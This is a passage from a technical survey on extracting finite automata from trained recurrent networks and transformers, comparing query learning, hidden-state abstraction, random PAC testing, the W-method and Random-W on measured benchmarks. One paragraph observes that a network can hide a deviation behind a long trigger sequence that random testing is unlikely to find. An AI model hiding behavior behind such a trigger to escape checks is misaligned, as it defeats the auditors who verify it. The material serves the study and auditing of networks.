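A trained network might also match no small automaton exactly, even if it comes close to one. Agnostic learning allows for this by asking only for a hypothesis almost as good as the best one in a given class. Karchmer (2023) explains in *Agnostic Membership Query Learning with Nontrivial Savings* that theorists believe this is hard even for parity functions, which check whether certain bits contain an odd number of 1s, but that membership queries make it efficient for these functions if the inputs are uniformly distributed. Karchmer extends agnostic learning with queries to richer classes, including small circuits of threshold gates, which are a simple kind of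 neural network. For circuits with slightly fewer gates than inputs, the algorithm still takes exponential time, but it needs only roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps instead of 2ⁿ, where n is now the number of input bits.

### Measured costs on the same targets

In March 2026, *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* compared learning from queries, learning from passive examples and gradient descent on more than a hundred controllers from SYNTCOMP, a competition for software that synthesizes controllers. RPNI, the passive method, arranges example traces in a tree and merges states as long as no example contradicts the merge. The gradient-based method trained state-space models, a type of recurrent network, from random initial weights.

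| Method | Targets reproduced perfectly | Simple arbiter | Kitchen timer, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L* | 77.3% | 888 queries, 100% accuracy | 11,775 queries, 100% accuracy |
| RPNI | 56.0% | 5,000 traces, 100% accuracy | 30,000 traces, 93.5% accuracy |
| State-space model | 33.3% | 1.8 million samples, 100% accuracy | 8.1 million samples, 1.1% accuracy |

The sample counts exaggerate the differences. The smallest sample in the experiment was 5,000 traces, so RPNI may have needed fewer for the arbiter. The figures for the state-space models count the same 9,000 training traces again on every pass. L* also had the advantage of noise-free answers to its membership queries, which came from the original automaton. The percentages are more informative. Only a third of the networks learned their target perfectly, even though the paper proves that a state-space model can represent any Moore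 machine exactly.

Most of L*'s failures were timeouts. On one family of benchmarks, with sizes from 10 to 70, it timed out at every size, while the trained networks reproduced 93 to 96 percent of the test traces. The comparison scored each timeout as zero, although an analyst could still use L*'s latest hypothesis as an approximation.

### Saving queries with prior knowledge

Fica and Otop give the learner advice in the form of rewrite rules. The rule 11 → 1 is valid for the intended gatekeeper, because a second confirmation in a row changes nothing. Before each membership query, the learner simplifies the word with the rules and checks whether it already has an answer for the result. For example, it needs only one query for 0110 and 010, because 0110 simplifies to 010.

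The learner can also use the rules to answer some equivalence queries. In a correct automaton, both sides of a rule lead from any given state to the same state. If the hypothesis violates this, the learner can construct two words that the target must classify the same way but the hypothesis classifies differently. One of them is a counterexample, and the learner can identify it with a single membership query.

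The savings were largest for systems made of two independent components, where the advice was that the order of their separate actions does not matter. For one target with 952 states, membership queries fell from 4.4 million to 1.2 million and equivalence queries from 220 to 4. Advice that repeating a certain symbol has no further effect reduced membership queries by only 5 percent on average. For 16 of 100 random automata, it increased them by up to 9 percent, because some counterexamples are less informative than others.

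Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, use the fact that in many systems, every output after an error is also an error. A learner that used this fact could skip the queries 0000 and 0001 after the gatekeeper rejected 000. The worst-case bound stays the same, but learning took far fewer symbols in their tests. The largest model they tested, a component of a chip-making machine, has 115 states. A learner with an exact description of which words lead to errors needed 8,368 symbols on average to learn it, including the tests that stood in for equivalence queries. Within a limit of a million symbols, the error-aware learner without that description found only 73 states, and ordinary L# found 27.

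Such an exact description is rarely available, and Kruger and colleagues had to extract theirs from an existing model. For the TLS protocol, they wrote cautious descriptions by hand from the public standard, and these still reduced the number of queries for every model.

The teacher's knowledge is sometimes incomplete, so Stan and colleagues let the teacher answer "don't know" or state an implication, for example that if the gate is open after some history, it is also open after one more confirmation. The learner then has to find only one of the automata that fit these answers. This can take more queries, because binary search no longer works when some answers are missing. Analyzing a counterexample of 1,000 symbols may take about 1,000 queries instead of ten, and in the worst case the number of access words grows exponentially. In tests where the task was to find an automaton that separates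 two languages, their program solved 98 percent of the cases in an average of 6 seconds, compared with 96 percent in an average of 24 seconds for an earlier tool.

Prior knowledge is riskier when the target is a trained network, because it usually describes the intended behavior, and the network may behave differently. For example, the rule 11 → 1 is false for the flawed gatekeeper that reopens when eleven confirmations follow 000. A learner that applies the rule simplifies that history to 0001, which the network rejects, so the learner can never represent the fault.

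Kruger and colleagues measured this kind of harm on the TLS models. When the learner skipped every word ruled out by a description that another algorithm had inferred from 10,000 random traces, 87 percent of the runs ended with an incorrect model. The learner could not discover the description's mistakes because it never tried those words. They also built a version that uses the description only to decide which queries to make first. If the teacher answers correctly, this version always reaches the correct model, but on the TLS models it usually needed about as many queries as learning without any description.

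## Checking equivalence by reading the network's internal states

A network cannot answer an equivalence query, but an analyst with white-box access can examine its internal activations as well as its verdicts. After each symbol, a recurrent network holds a vector of numbers, its hidden state. Its later outputs depend only on that vector and the symbols still to come, so the analyst can look for the automaton's states among the vectors. If the gatekeeper network has learned its rule, the vectors after 0, 10 and 110 should lie close together, because all three strings lead to the state One.

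### Grids and clusters

Researchers extracted automata from hidden states long before anyone applied L* to a network. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) found that the hidden states of trained networks cluster in small regions. They assumed that similar vectors stay similar after the network reads the same symbol, so they divided the space into a grid and treated all the vectors in a cell as one state.

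Their procedure divides the range of each number in the vector into q equal intervals, which splits the space of vectors into cells. It starts in the cell that contains the network's initial vector, feeds the network each symbol in turn and records which cells the new vectors fall into. It repeats this only from cells it has not visited before. Each visited cell becomes a state, and the first vector found in the cell determines that state's verdict and transitions.

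*An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates the case q = 2 with the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), which gets the code 1, 0, 0 because only its first number is above one half. Three numbers allow eight codes, and d numbers allow q^d. Omlin and Giles worked with networks of 8 hidden values, which gives 256 cells. With 50 values there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) cells. The procedure visits only the cells that the network reaches, but there can still be very many of these, because the placement of the grid lines doesn't depend on where the vectors lie. A tight group of vectors that straddles the dividing line in ten dimensions can occupy 1,024 cells, even if they all represent the same state.

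A coarser grid has the opposite problem of merging histories that belong to different Myhill–Nerode classes. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that no method is known for choosing the resolution, so practitioners try several values. The choice can change the result. Omlin and Giles could extract different automata from the same network, all consistent with its training set.

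Clustering avoids the exponential number of cells. The k-means algorithm groups a sample of hidden states around k centers, so the automaton has about k states however long the vectors are. *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) chooses the smallest k for which the automaton matches nearly all of the network's classifications on a validation set. But clustering still fixes the partition before extraction begins, so if two different states fall into one cluster, the procedure cannot detect and correct the mistake.

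### Comparing two models of the same network

In 2018, Weiss and colleagues combined the partition with L* so that the partition could be repaired. Their procedure answers membership queries by running the network. For an equivalence query, it compares the L* hypothesis with a second automaton, the abstraction, which it builds from a partition of the hidden states as Omlin and Giles did. If the two automata classify a word differently, running the network on that word shows which one is wrong.

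The procedure works as follows:

1. Begin with a single cell that contains every possible hidden state.
2. Explore the abstraction and the hypothesis in parallel, shortest words first, and record which state of the hypothesis each cell corresponds to.
3. If the network and the hypothesis give different verdicts on a word along the way, return that word as a counterexample.
4. If one cell corresponds to two different states of the hypothesis, find a suffix that separates those states. Append it to the words that led to the cell and run the network on the results. If the network contradicts the hypothesis on any of them, return that word as a counterexample. Otherwise, split the cell and start exploring again.
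5. If the exploration ends without a conflict, accept the hypothesis.

Weiss and colleagues call the conflict in step 3 a classification conflict and the one in step 4 a clustering conflict. A separating suffix always exists in step 4, because L* proposes only minimal automata, in which no two states are equivalent. The reverse case, where several cells correspond to one state of the hypothesis, is harmless.

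Suppose L* has proposed the correct four-state gatekeeper and the partition still has one cell. The exploration starts with the empty word, so the cell corresponds to Clear. After a 0, the network's vector is in the same cell, but the hypothesis has moved to One. The suffix 00 separates these two states, so the procedure runs the network on 00 and 000. The network accepts 00 and rejects 000, as the hypothesis predicts. The partition is therefore too coarse, and the procedure splits the cell to separate the vector after 0 from the initial vector.

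If L* had instead proposed a machine that locks after four 0s, the separating suffix would have been 000. That machine accepts the word 000 but the network rejects it, so 000 would be a counterexample and the partition would stay the same.

The procedure splits a cell by training a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between two groups of points as far as possible from both. Weiss and colleagues use a version that can draw curved boundaries. Each split adds one cell, so the number of cells depends on the number of conflicts, not on the length of the vectors.

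Such a coarse partition can end the search too early. With one cell and a one-state hypothesis, the exploration finds no conflict, so the teacher accepts the hypothesis immediately. Weiss and colleagues therefore give the teacher one accepted and one rejected word to check at every equivalence query. They also make the first split much finer than the rest by cutting the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most, which creates up to 1,024 cells.

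These precautions were essential. In an extended version of the paper, Weiss and colleagues removed them and repeated the extraction on networks that had learned random ten-state languages. The automata extracted from gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type of recurrent network, had about two states on average and agreed with the networks on at most 60 percent of the test words.

### What a yes does and does not prove

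Every counterexample is real because the procedure has checked it on the network, and every split rests on words that the network classifies differently. So if L* returns a large automaton, the network's behavior really is that complicated, whereas a large automaton from a grid may only reflect badly placed grid lines.

A yes answer is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the hypothesis agrees with the abstraction. Weiss and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee agreement with the network. The abstraction derives each cell's transitions from a single vector, but other vectors in the cell may behave differently later.

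The flawed gatekeeper, which reopens when eleven confirmations follow 000, shows how this check can miss an error. After 000, the exploration reaches a cell that corresponds to Locked, and it tries 0000 and 0001 next. If both vectors fall into the same cell and the network rejects both words, the exploration finds no conflict and does not extend either word, so it never tries the word with eleven confirmations. The network's vectors must change as confirmations accumulate, or it could not count them, but a coarse cell can contain all of those vectors.

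This kind of failure also occurred in the 2018 experiments. In one run, the procedure accepted a two-state automaton for a network that had learned a five-state language, and the automaton matched the network poorly.

### Results on small regular languages

The method took under two seconds on each of the seven Tomita grammars, but these grammars were too easy to be a strong test. In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues also recovered all seven by testing each hypothesis only on random words, which took about ten seconds per network.

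Random languages with ten states and three symbols are harder. Weiss and colleagues trained nine GRUs on such languages in 2018 and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. On average, the automata matched their networks on at least 99.8 percent of random words, even words of 1,000 symbols. Extraction recovered the exact target language from 36 of 54 networks of different types and sizes.

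The grid method failed on the same nine networks even with q = 2 and 1,000 seconds to run. It often produced more than 60,000 states without finding all their transitions, so the automata could classify almost no words of 1,000 symbols.

The extended version repeats the comparison with more networks and adds k-means clustering. The table shows averages over ten networks of each type, all with a hidden size of 100 and trained on ten-state languages. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) are another common type of recurrent network.

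| Network | Method | Time | States | Agreement on words of 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | L* with a refined partition | 14 s | 23 | 100% |
| GRU | k-means | 27 s | 10.5 | 94% |
| GRU | Grid | 500 s (limit) | 103,488 | 100%, but only 6% of words covered |
| LSTM | L* with a refined partition | 21 s | 23 | 99% |
| LSTM | k-means | 63 s | 12 | 74% |
| LSTM | Grid | 500 s (limit) | 83,402 | 100%, but only 2% of words covered |

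The grid's perfect agreement may mean little. The grid had so many cells that almost every vector may have had its own, in which case the automaton merely repeated the network's classifications. Clustering was competitive with L* on GRUs and did as well on smaller languages. It did much worse on LSTMs, and Weiss and colleagues could not explain why.

### Balanced parentheses

The advantage over random testing is clearest when counterexamples are rare. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognize balanced parentheses with the letters a to z scattered among them. No DFA accepts exactly this language, but a DFA can handle parentheses up to a fixed nesting depth. L* proposed a series of such automata, adding one more level of nesting after each counterexample.

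A random four-symbol word from this 28-symbol alphabet has about a 1 in 615,000 chance of being (()). Allowing letters in between makes nesting somewhat more likely, but random testing still took 33 seconds to find the GRU's first nested counterexample, (()i)ma, and found no others within the 400-second limit. Reading the hidden states produced (()) in about a second, then ((())) and so on. The resulting automata reached depth 8 for both networks, while those from random testing reached depth 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM. Clustering did not learn any depth correctly.

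Near the end of the GRU's extraction, the procedure returned a word that the network accepted even though its parentheses were unbalanced. The network had correctly classified all of its roughly 44,700 training words, which included parentheses nested up to 11 levels deep. The next automaton was larger and no longer matched balanced parentheses up to any fixed depth, because it also had to describe the network's mistakes.

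### Why extractions time out

Extraction never produced a usable automaton from the email network that accepted 25.net despite its perfect test score. After 178 seconds, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, which predicted the network's classifications on the training set only slightly better than chance. L* was still building the next hypothesis when it reached the 400-second limit. The extraction still exposed the network's errors, which neither alternative did. Random testing found no counterexample beyond the one supplied at the start, and clustering returned an automaton that rejects everything.

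Another LSTM learned a language in which the digits 1 to 5 must appear in order, with letters allowed in between. It too had perfect training and test scores. L* proposed the intended automaton in under ten seconds. After another 85 seconds of searching, the procedure rejected this automaton because the network wrongly accepted aca11, whose only digit is 1. When time ran out, the extracted automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on the whole training set.

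Allowing more time for extraction does not help much. In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from 40 networks that had learned their languages badly, with average test accuracies below 80 percent. For the smaller LSTMs, raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the average hypothesis size from 116 to 810 states, but agreement on long words rose only from 85 to 90 percent.

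The equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average, while every 1,000-second run spent at least 314 seconds on the membership queries that followed a single counterexample. The partition ended with between 1,029 and 1,035 cells on average, nearly all of which must have come from the first split. Weiss and colleagues suggest replacing L* with a more efficient learner such as TTT. This would save time but could not make the automata smaller, because their size reflects the networks' behavior.

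### Simpler boundaries

The support vector machines are also more elaborate than necessary. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, replace them with a flat boundary halfway between two conflicting vectors. If the vectors are h₁ and h₂, their midpoint is m = (h₁ + h₂)/2, and the boundary consists of all points h for which

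(h₂ − h₁) · (h − m) = 0.

The sign of the left-hand side shows which side of the boundary a vector is on. This takes one subtraction and one dot product, with no classifier to train. The boundary does not depend on the other vectors in the cell, so it may leave some of them on the wrong side, but later conflicts can correct that.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested the method on 27 small languages, using networks with 16 hidden units and a ten-second time limit. Their search tries words in a fixed order instead of exploring the abstraction. It can stop once the words are more than five symbols longer than the last counterexample, but most runs continued until the time limit. The extracted automata agreed with 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs on every word up to the maximum training length of 10 or 15 symbols. The same procedure was significantly slower with support vector machines.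 Starting from k-means clusters saved no time, because computing the clusters took as long as the refinements they replaced.

In one of the two LSTM failures, extraction ran out of time before it reached a large enough DFA. The language contains the words whose fifth symbol from the end is a 1, and its smallest DFA has 32 states. The LSTM had learned the language with 99 percent accuracy, but the last hypothesis had 28 states and agreed with the network on only 68 percent of words.

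On the fifth Tomita grammar, by contrast, extraction succeeded even though training had failed. Half of the words the networks accepted were not in the language, and the extracted four-state automata reproduced these errors exactly.

Some recent work extracts automata from hidden states without queries. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) arranges recorded runs of a network in a tree and merges states whose similarity score is below a threshold. The user has to choose this threshold, so the problem of choosing a resolution remains in another form. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) uses the hidden states of recurrent networks to build transducers, automata that translate one string into another. It uses the network only as a means of learning the transducer from examples.

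### Finding states in a transformer

A transformer processes the whole word at once, with each position able to draw directly on earlier ones, instead of updating a hidden state after each symbol. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, nevertheless argue that a transformer that recognizes a regular language must in effect compute the automaton's state. They look for this state in the vector of activations that the final layer converts into an output. The transformer computes this vector afresh for each word, but the method of Weiss and colleagues otherwise works as before.

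Adriaensen and Maene extract Moore machines, which attach a label to every state, because researchers train transformers on several tasks that each amount to such a labelling. A transformer may have to predict whether a word is accepted, which state the target automaton is in, or which symbols can come next.

The models are small one-layer transformers, trained to predict states on words of 32 symbols and tested on words of 100. The table gives accuracy and agreement over the last ten positions of the test words. All figures except those in the last column are averages over three runs.

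| Language | Accuracy of the transformer | Average length without an error | Agreement of the machine with the transformer | Target machine returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words starting with 1 | 65.0% | 59 | 65.0% | 2 of 3 |
| Only 1s | 100% | 101 | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Position in a row of 2 squares | 100% | 101 | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Position in a row of 3 squares | 95.0% | 77 | 95.0% | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets, depth 1 | 99.6% | 88 | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
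| Brackets, depth 2 | 100% | 45 | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Parity (odd number of 1s) | 45.8% | 17 | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |

Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method returns the right machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. The row for Parity shows that it can also return the right machine when the transformer has not. On long words, the transformers predicted the state no better than chance, yet two of the three extractions returned the correct two-state machine. A two-state machine leaves very little to explore, so the search ended after a few short words, which the transformers classified correctly. An analyst who saw only the extracted machine would wrongly conclude that the network had learned Parity.

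A milder version of the problem affects the row of three squares. All three extractions returned the target machine, so its 5 percent disagreement with the transformers comes entirely from their errors on long words. The extracted machine describes what the transformers should have learned and omits these errors.

### A misleading measure of success

Extraction also exposed a flaw in sequence accuracy, a common measure for transformers that predict which symbols can come next. This measure counts a word as accepted if the transformer predicts that each symbol in the word can come next and that the word can end where it does. Once the transformer rules out a symbol in the word, its later predictions don't affect the score.

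A gatekeeper could therefore get a perfect score without a Locked state, as long as it ruled out a third 0 in a row. If it returned to Clear at the next confirmation after a third 0, the measure would not count the error, because the word had already failed. Adriaensen and Maene show that a machine for one of the row-of-squares languages can score perfectly on a bracket language in the same way. The extracted machine shows the difference because it includes what happens after the forbidden symbol.

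Training only on accepted words has a similar effect. These words never pass through a state like Locked, so the training data has no examples of what to do there. Transformers trained this way on the language of only 1s scored 0 percent on the last ten positions of the test words. The machines extracted from these transformers agreed with them perfectly and matched the target machine except for its missing rejecting state, which makes the cause of the failure easy to see.

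### Extracting through a second network

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, use a less direct method. They train a recurrent network to imitate a BERT-type transformer, which reads whole sentences to classify them. The recurrent network has to reproduce both the transformer's classifications and the final vector from which the transformer computes them. They then apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to the recurrent network.

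The automata agreed perfectly with the transformers on many languages the transformers had learned, including the gatekeeper's. Agreement was much lower on languages the transformers had not learned, at about 76 percent for the fifth and sixth Tomita grammars and 69 percent for binary numbers divisible by three. Copying the vectors helped, since agreement on the sixth Tomita grammar fell to 51 percent without it.

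Adriaensen and Maene object that the extracted states belong to the intermediate recurrent network, not the transformer, so using the intermediate network is unnecessary. Using it also weakens the guarantee about counterexamples, because a word that refutes the hypothesis for the recurrent network may not refute it for the transformer. On the sixth Tomita grammar, the two networks agreed on only 53 percent of words.

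This makes one of Zhang and colleagues' conclusions uncertain. For difficult languages, they extracted automata with around 30 states where fewer than ten would be enough, and they take the extra states as a sign that transformers memorize sequences instead of learning the rule. The extra states could equally come from the recurrent network's imitation of the transformer. Their result for Parity is also hard to reconcile with the method. The automaton agreed with the transformer on 99.6 percent of words, but the recurrent network from which they extracted it agreed on only 49.9 percent.

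Later evidence supports looking for states in the transformer itself, at least when training has succeeded. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) trained transformers to predict the next symbol in three regular languages and tried to read the automaton's state from their activations. For the two languages that the transformers learned perfectly, flat boundaries separated the activation vectors of different states. For the third, where the best accuracy was 98.3 percent, the vectors of different states were mixed.

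## Checking equivalence by testing the network from outside

An analyst who cannot see a network's hidden states can still run the network on test words and compare its outputs with those of the hypothesis. The method is the same for a recurrent network, a transformer or a model behind an interface. If all the outputs match, how strongly this supports equivalence depends on how the analyst chose the words.

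### Angluin's random tests

Angluin replaces each equivalence query with a batch of words drawn at random from a distribution D. If the network and the hypothesis classify any word in the batch differently, the learner uses that word as the counterexample. Otherwise, the learner stops and returns the hypothesis.

The batch size needed depends on how likely a bad hypothesis is to pass every test. A hypothesis is bad if it disagrees with the network on at least a fraction ε of the words drawn from D. Each random word exposes a bad hypothesis with probability at least ε, so a bad hypothesis passes q independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is less than e^(−εq).

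With (1/ε) ln(1/δ) tests, this probability would be below δ. But the learner may propose many hypotheses, and each one is another chance to accept a bad one. Angluin therefore makes the batches grow. In round i, counting from 0, the number of tests is

qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + (i + 1) ln 2),

rounded up. Putting qᵢ into e^(−εq) gives δ/2^(i+1), so the chance of accepting a bad hypothesis is below δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second and δ/8 in the third. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The sum δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … stays below δ however many rounds the learner needs. Each round requires fresh words, because the learner has already fitted its hypothesis to the earlier counterexamples.

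For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first round takes 1,000 × (ln 100 + ln 2), or 5,299 tests. Each later round adds about 693, so the tenth takes 11,537. The number of tests in a given round does not depend on the size of the network, the alphabet or the automaton. Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 for more confidence adds only about 4,600 tests per round, but making ε ten times smaller for more accuracy multiplies the number of tests by ten.

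The same substitution works beyond automata. Gourdeau (2023) states the general theorem in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*: if a class of rules can be learned exactly and efficiently from membership and equivalence queries, it can also be PAC-learned efficiently from random examples and membership queries.

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the idea to networks with an algorithm that returns a DFA approximately correct with respect to the network. In the same year, Weiss and colleagues combined L* with hidden states. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, notes that one reason to query the network rather than its training data is that the data may no longer be available.

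A network's language need not be regular, so L* might never stop. Mayr's version, Bounded-L*, therefore adds limits that end learning. If the learner stops only because it hit a limit, the PAC guarantee does not cover its hypothesis, which has not passed a batch of tests. An analyst can still estimate the hypothesis's error by counting how often it disagrees with the network on fresh random words.

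### Which words the guarantee covers

Suppose a gatekeeper network follows its rule except on words that begin with one particular sequence of 20 symbols, where it always gives the opposite verdict. If the test words are random bits, about one in a million (2²⁰) begins with that sequence, so the 5,299 tests of the first round have about a 0.5 percent chance of finding the deviation.

The guarantee still holds, because the fraction of words on which the four-state automaton errs is only a thousandth of ε. An even chance of finding the deviation would take about 727,000 tests, or a little more than a minute at 10,000 queries a second. If the sequence were 40 symbols long, it would take more than two years at the same rate. Someone who deliberately hides a behavior can choose the length of the sequence.

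In Valiant's original setting, D is whatever process supplies the examples, and the learner's hypothesis is later used on inputs from the same process. In extraction, the analyst usually generates the words and the network only labels them, so the analyst chooses D. The guarantee then applies to words drawn from D, but the network's users may send it very different ones. Words recorded from actual use are a better choice, as long as future use resembles past use. If the network is a language model, it can also generate the words itself.

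Gourdeau studies a stricter standard, under which the hypothesis must match the target on a random input and on every input that an adversary can make from it by changing a few bits. If D can be any distribution, no learner can meet this standard from random examples for any non-trivial class of rules, even when the adversary can change only one bit. Under the uniform distribution, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of bits the adversary may change, even for rules that only require certain bits to be 1. Membership queries close to the random examples do not remove this exponential growth. These results don't rule out extraction with L*, which can query any word, but they show that random tests may reveal little about neighboring inputs.

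Recorded data can also replace random tests. *Extracting automata from neural networks using active learning* (Xu, 2021) uses a passive method to build a second automaton from part of the training data, then compares the L* hypothesis with it. As in the comparison by Weiss and colleagues, a disagreement may come from an error in either automaton.

The network in Xu's experiments classifies images of handwritten digits, so Xu first has to turn each image into a word. The best encoding marks every pixel as dark or bright and replaces each row of 28 pixels with the number of bright pixels in it, which gives an alphabet of 29 symbols. The extracted DFA classified digits better than DFAs learned passively, but worse than the network. Many images share the same word, and the network may classify them differently, so a membership query may have no single right answer.

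### The W-method

Engineers face a similar problem when they test whether a device conforms to its specification. If they can bound the number of states in the device, a finite set of tests can settle the question. Tsun Chow published a way to build such a set, the W-method, in 1978. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) describes how to use it for equivalence queries.

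Suppose that the hypothesis has n states and the network has at most k more. Each test word consists of three parts:

1. a prefix, which leads to a state of the hypothesis and then along one of its transitions;
2. a middle part, which can be any word of up to k symbols, including the empty word;
3. an ending from a set W of suffixes that together separate every pair of states in the hypothesis.

If the network gives the predicted verdict on every combination, the hypothesis is exactly right. The endings show that the network has at least n different states, one for each state of the hypothesis. At most k others remain, and the network can reach any of them from the first n in at most k symbols. The prefixes and middle parts therefore take the network through all its transitions, and the endings check where each one leads. If two tests brought the network to the same state but the hypothesis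 to different states, some ending would distinguish the hypothesis's two states, and the network could not match both predictions. So each state of the network corresponds to a single state of the hypothesis, with the same verdict and matching transitions.

The four-state gatekeeper has eight prefixes, and the endings ε, 0 and 00 separate all its states, so k = 0 gives 24 combinations. The flawed gatekeeper that reopens when eleven confirmations follow 000 has 14 states if it then starts again in Clear, because it needs eleven locked states to count the confirmations. With k = 10 there are 49,128 combinations, including 000 followed by eleven 1s, which exposes the flaw. With k = 9, the flawed network passes all 24,552 combinations. The method is therefore reliable only if the network has no more states than the assumed limit.

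The number of middle parts grows exponentially with k. With 10 symbols and five extra states, there are 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 middle parts for each prefix, and each must be tested with every ending. With the 28 symbols of the parentheses language, there are almost 18 million.

A trustworthy limit on the number of states is also hard to find. Muškardin points out that knowing a specification has ten states doesn't help much in bounding the implementation, because bugs often add states. For a trained network, the only certain limit may come from counting the bits in its hidden state, which gave 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ states for the gatekeeper network of Weiss and colleagues.

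### Random-W

The Random-W method samples tests that have the same structure as the W-method's. For each state of the hypothesis, it generates a fixed number of words, each made up of the state's access word, a random middle part of a chosen length and a random ending from W. The number of tests therefore grows in proportion to the number of states, and states that random words would rarely reach get as many tests as the others.

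A six-digit lock that clicks after each correct digit shows the advantage. Once the hypothesis includes the first five digits, a purely random word still has only a one-in-a-million chance of containing the whole code. Random-W begins some of its words with the five known digits, and in those words the next random digit has a one-in-ten chance of completing the code.

If the lock is silent, the first hypothesis has a single state that rejects everything, so Random-W has no useful state to start from and does no better than random words. The same is true of the 20-symbol sequence above if the network's classifications don't change until the sequence is complete. Random-W also lacks a guarantee like the W-method's. It doesn't directly give a PAC guarantee either, because the distribution it samples from changes with every hypothesis.

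An analyst can avoid the last problem by running Angluin's random batch on every hypothesis that Random-W fails to refute. Each batch consists of fresh words drawn from a fixed distribution, so the union bound still applies.

### Three kinds of check on the same networks

In experiments first published in 2022, Muškardin and three coauthors compared Random-W with Angluin's random tests and with the hidden-state method of Weiss and colleagues. They trained recurrent networks with two layers of 50 units on the Tomita grammars until the networks made no errors on the training and validation data. They then ran L* with each kind of check for up to 500 seconds. The table gives the number of states in the extracted automata and in the smallest correct automaton.

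| Tomita grammar | Correct automaton | Hidden states | Random tests | Random-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 (gatekeeper) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

Because L* never adds unnecessary states, the larger automata reflect real distinctions in the networks' behavior. Every network that looked perfect on its validation data, except the gatekeeper network, had learned something other than its grammar. The hidden-state check missed most of these errors, and for the seventh grammar it accepted an automaton with too few states to describe the grammar.

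A larger automaton is not always more useful. Muškardin treats size as a measure of accuracy, but size shows how many distinctions L* has found, not how often they matter. The five-state automaton for the third grammar is readable and probably right about nearly all random words. The 3,945-state automaton is better evidence that the network has faults, but it is too large to read.

In a separate run on the third grammar, both Random-W and the random tests needed only two counterexamples to reach the correct five-state automaton. Random-W took 1,428 tests to refute that automaton and so find the network's first error, while the random tests took 33,929. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, Angluin's formula gives only 6,685 tests for the third round, so learning with random tests would have stopped at the five-state automaton.

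After the first error, Random-W never needed more than 124 tests to find the next counterexample, and its hypothesis grew to 431 states within six more counterexamples. Each counterexample adds states from which new tests can start, which makes the next error easier to find. Random testing, which doesn't use the hypothesis this way, needed another 20,143 and 30,111 tests to find its next two counterexamples, and its hypothesis stopped at 46 states.

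The comparison on balanced parentheses is more direct, because Muškardin and coauthors used Random-W to test automata that had already passed the other checks. The hidden-state check had stopped after finding the counterexamples `))` and `(())`, although the same method had reached a nesting depth of 8 on the networks that Weiss and colleagues trained. Random-W found the next counterexample in 4.6 seconds and five more in under 5 seconds each.

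The random tests also stopped after two counterexamples. They used ε = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and words of 4 to 20 symbols, with every symbol equally likely. Random-W then found further counterexamples, using an average of 166 tests for each. The random tests could miss these without violating the PAC guarantee, because deeply nested parentheses are very rare among the words they sample.

Knowledge of the language made the search faster still. Letters don't affect whether parentheses balance, so when a test picks symbols uniformly, 26 out of 28 on average change nothing. Muškardin's transition-focus method walks through the hypothesis and usually (for example, 80 percent of the time) picks a symbol that leads to a different state. It needed at most 14 tests to find each of six counterexamples to the automaton that had passed the random tests.

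### The TAYSIR competition

In a competition in the spring of 2023, participants tried extraction on networks they had not trained. Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023, *TAYSIR Competition*) trained more than 10,000 networks and selected 21 for the contest. They left out networks that had learned their task too poorly and those for which a simple clustering or matrix method already gave a good model. The first track used 11 networks that classified sequences as accepted or rejected, and the second used 10 that modeled the probabilities of sequences.

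Participants received each network with its validation data and could submit any kind of simpler model. The organizers compared the submissions with the network's outputs on hidden test data, even where they knew the correct answers. Disagreement with the network counted for half of the score, and memory use and running time for a quarter each. More than 40 teams registered, but only seven submitted a model.

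*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning method. The team learned automata with L* or with Kearns and Vazirani's tree algorithm, and answered equivalence queries using tests guided by the hypothesis and words from the validation data. The tree algorithm adds one state per round, so limiting the number of rounds also limits the size of the automaton, which was useful for networks that no small automaton seemed to match.

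The table shows the team's results in the first track. Where the team stopped learning after a fixed number of rounds, the table gives the approximate size implied by that limit. SRN stands for simple recurrent network.

| Task | Network | Trained on | Network's accuracy | States extracted | Disagreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SRN | Regular language | 99.8% | 7,708 | 7.5% |
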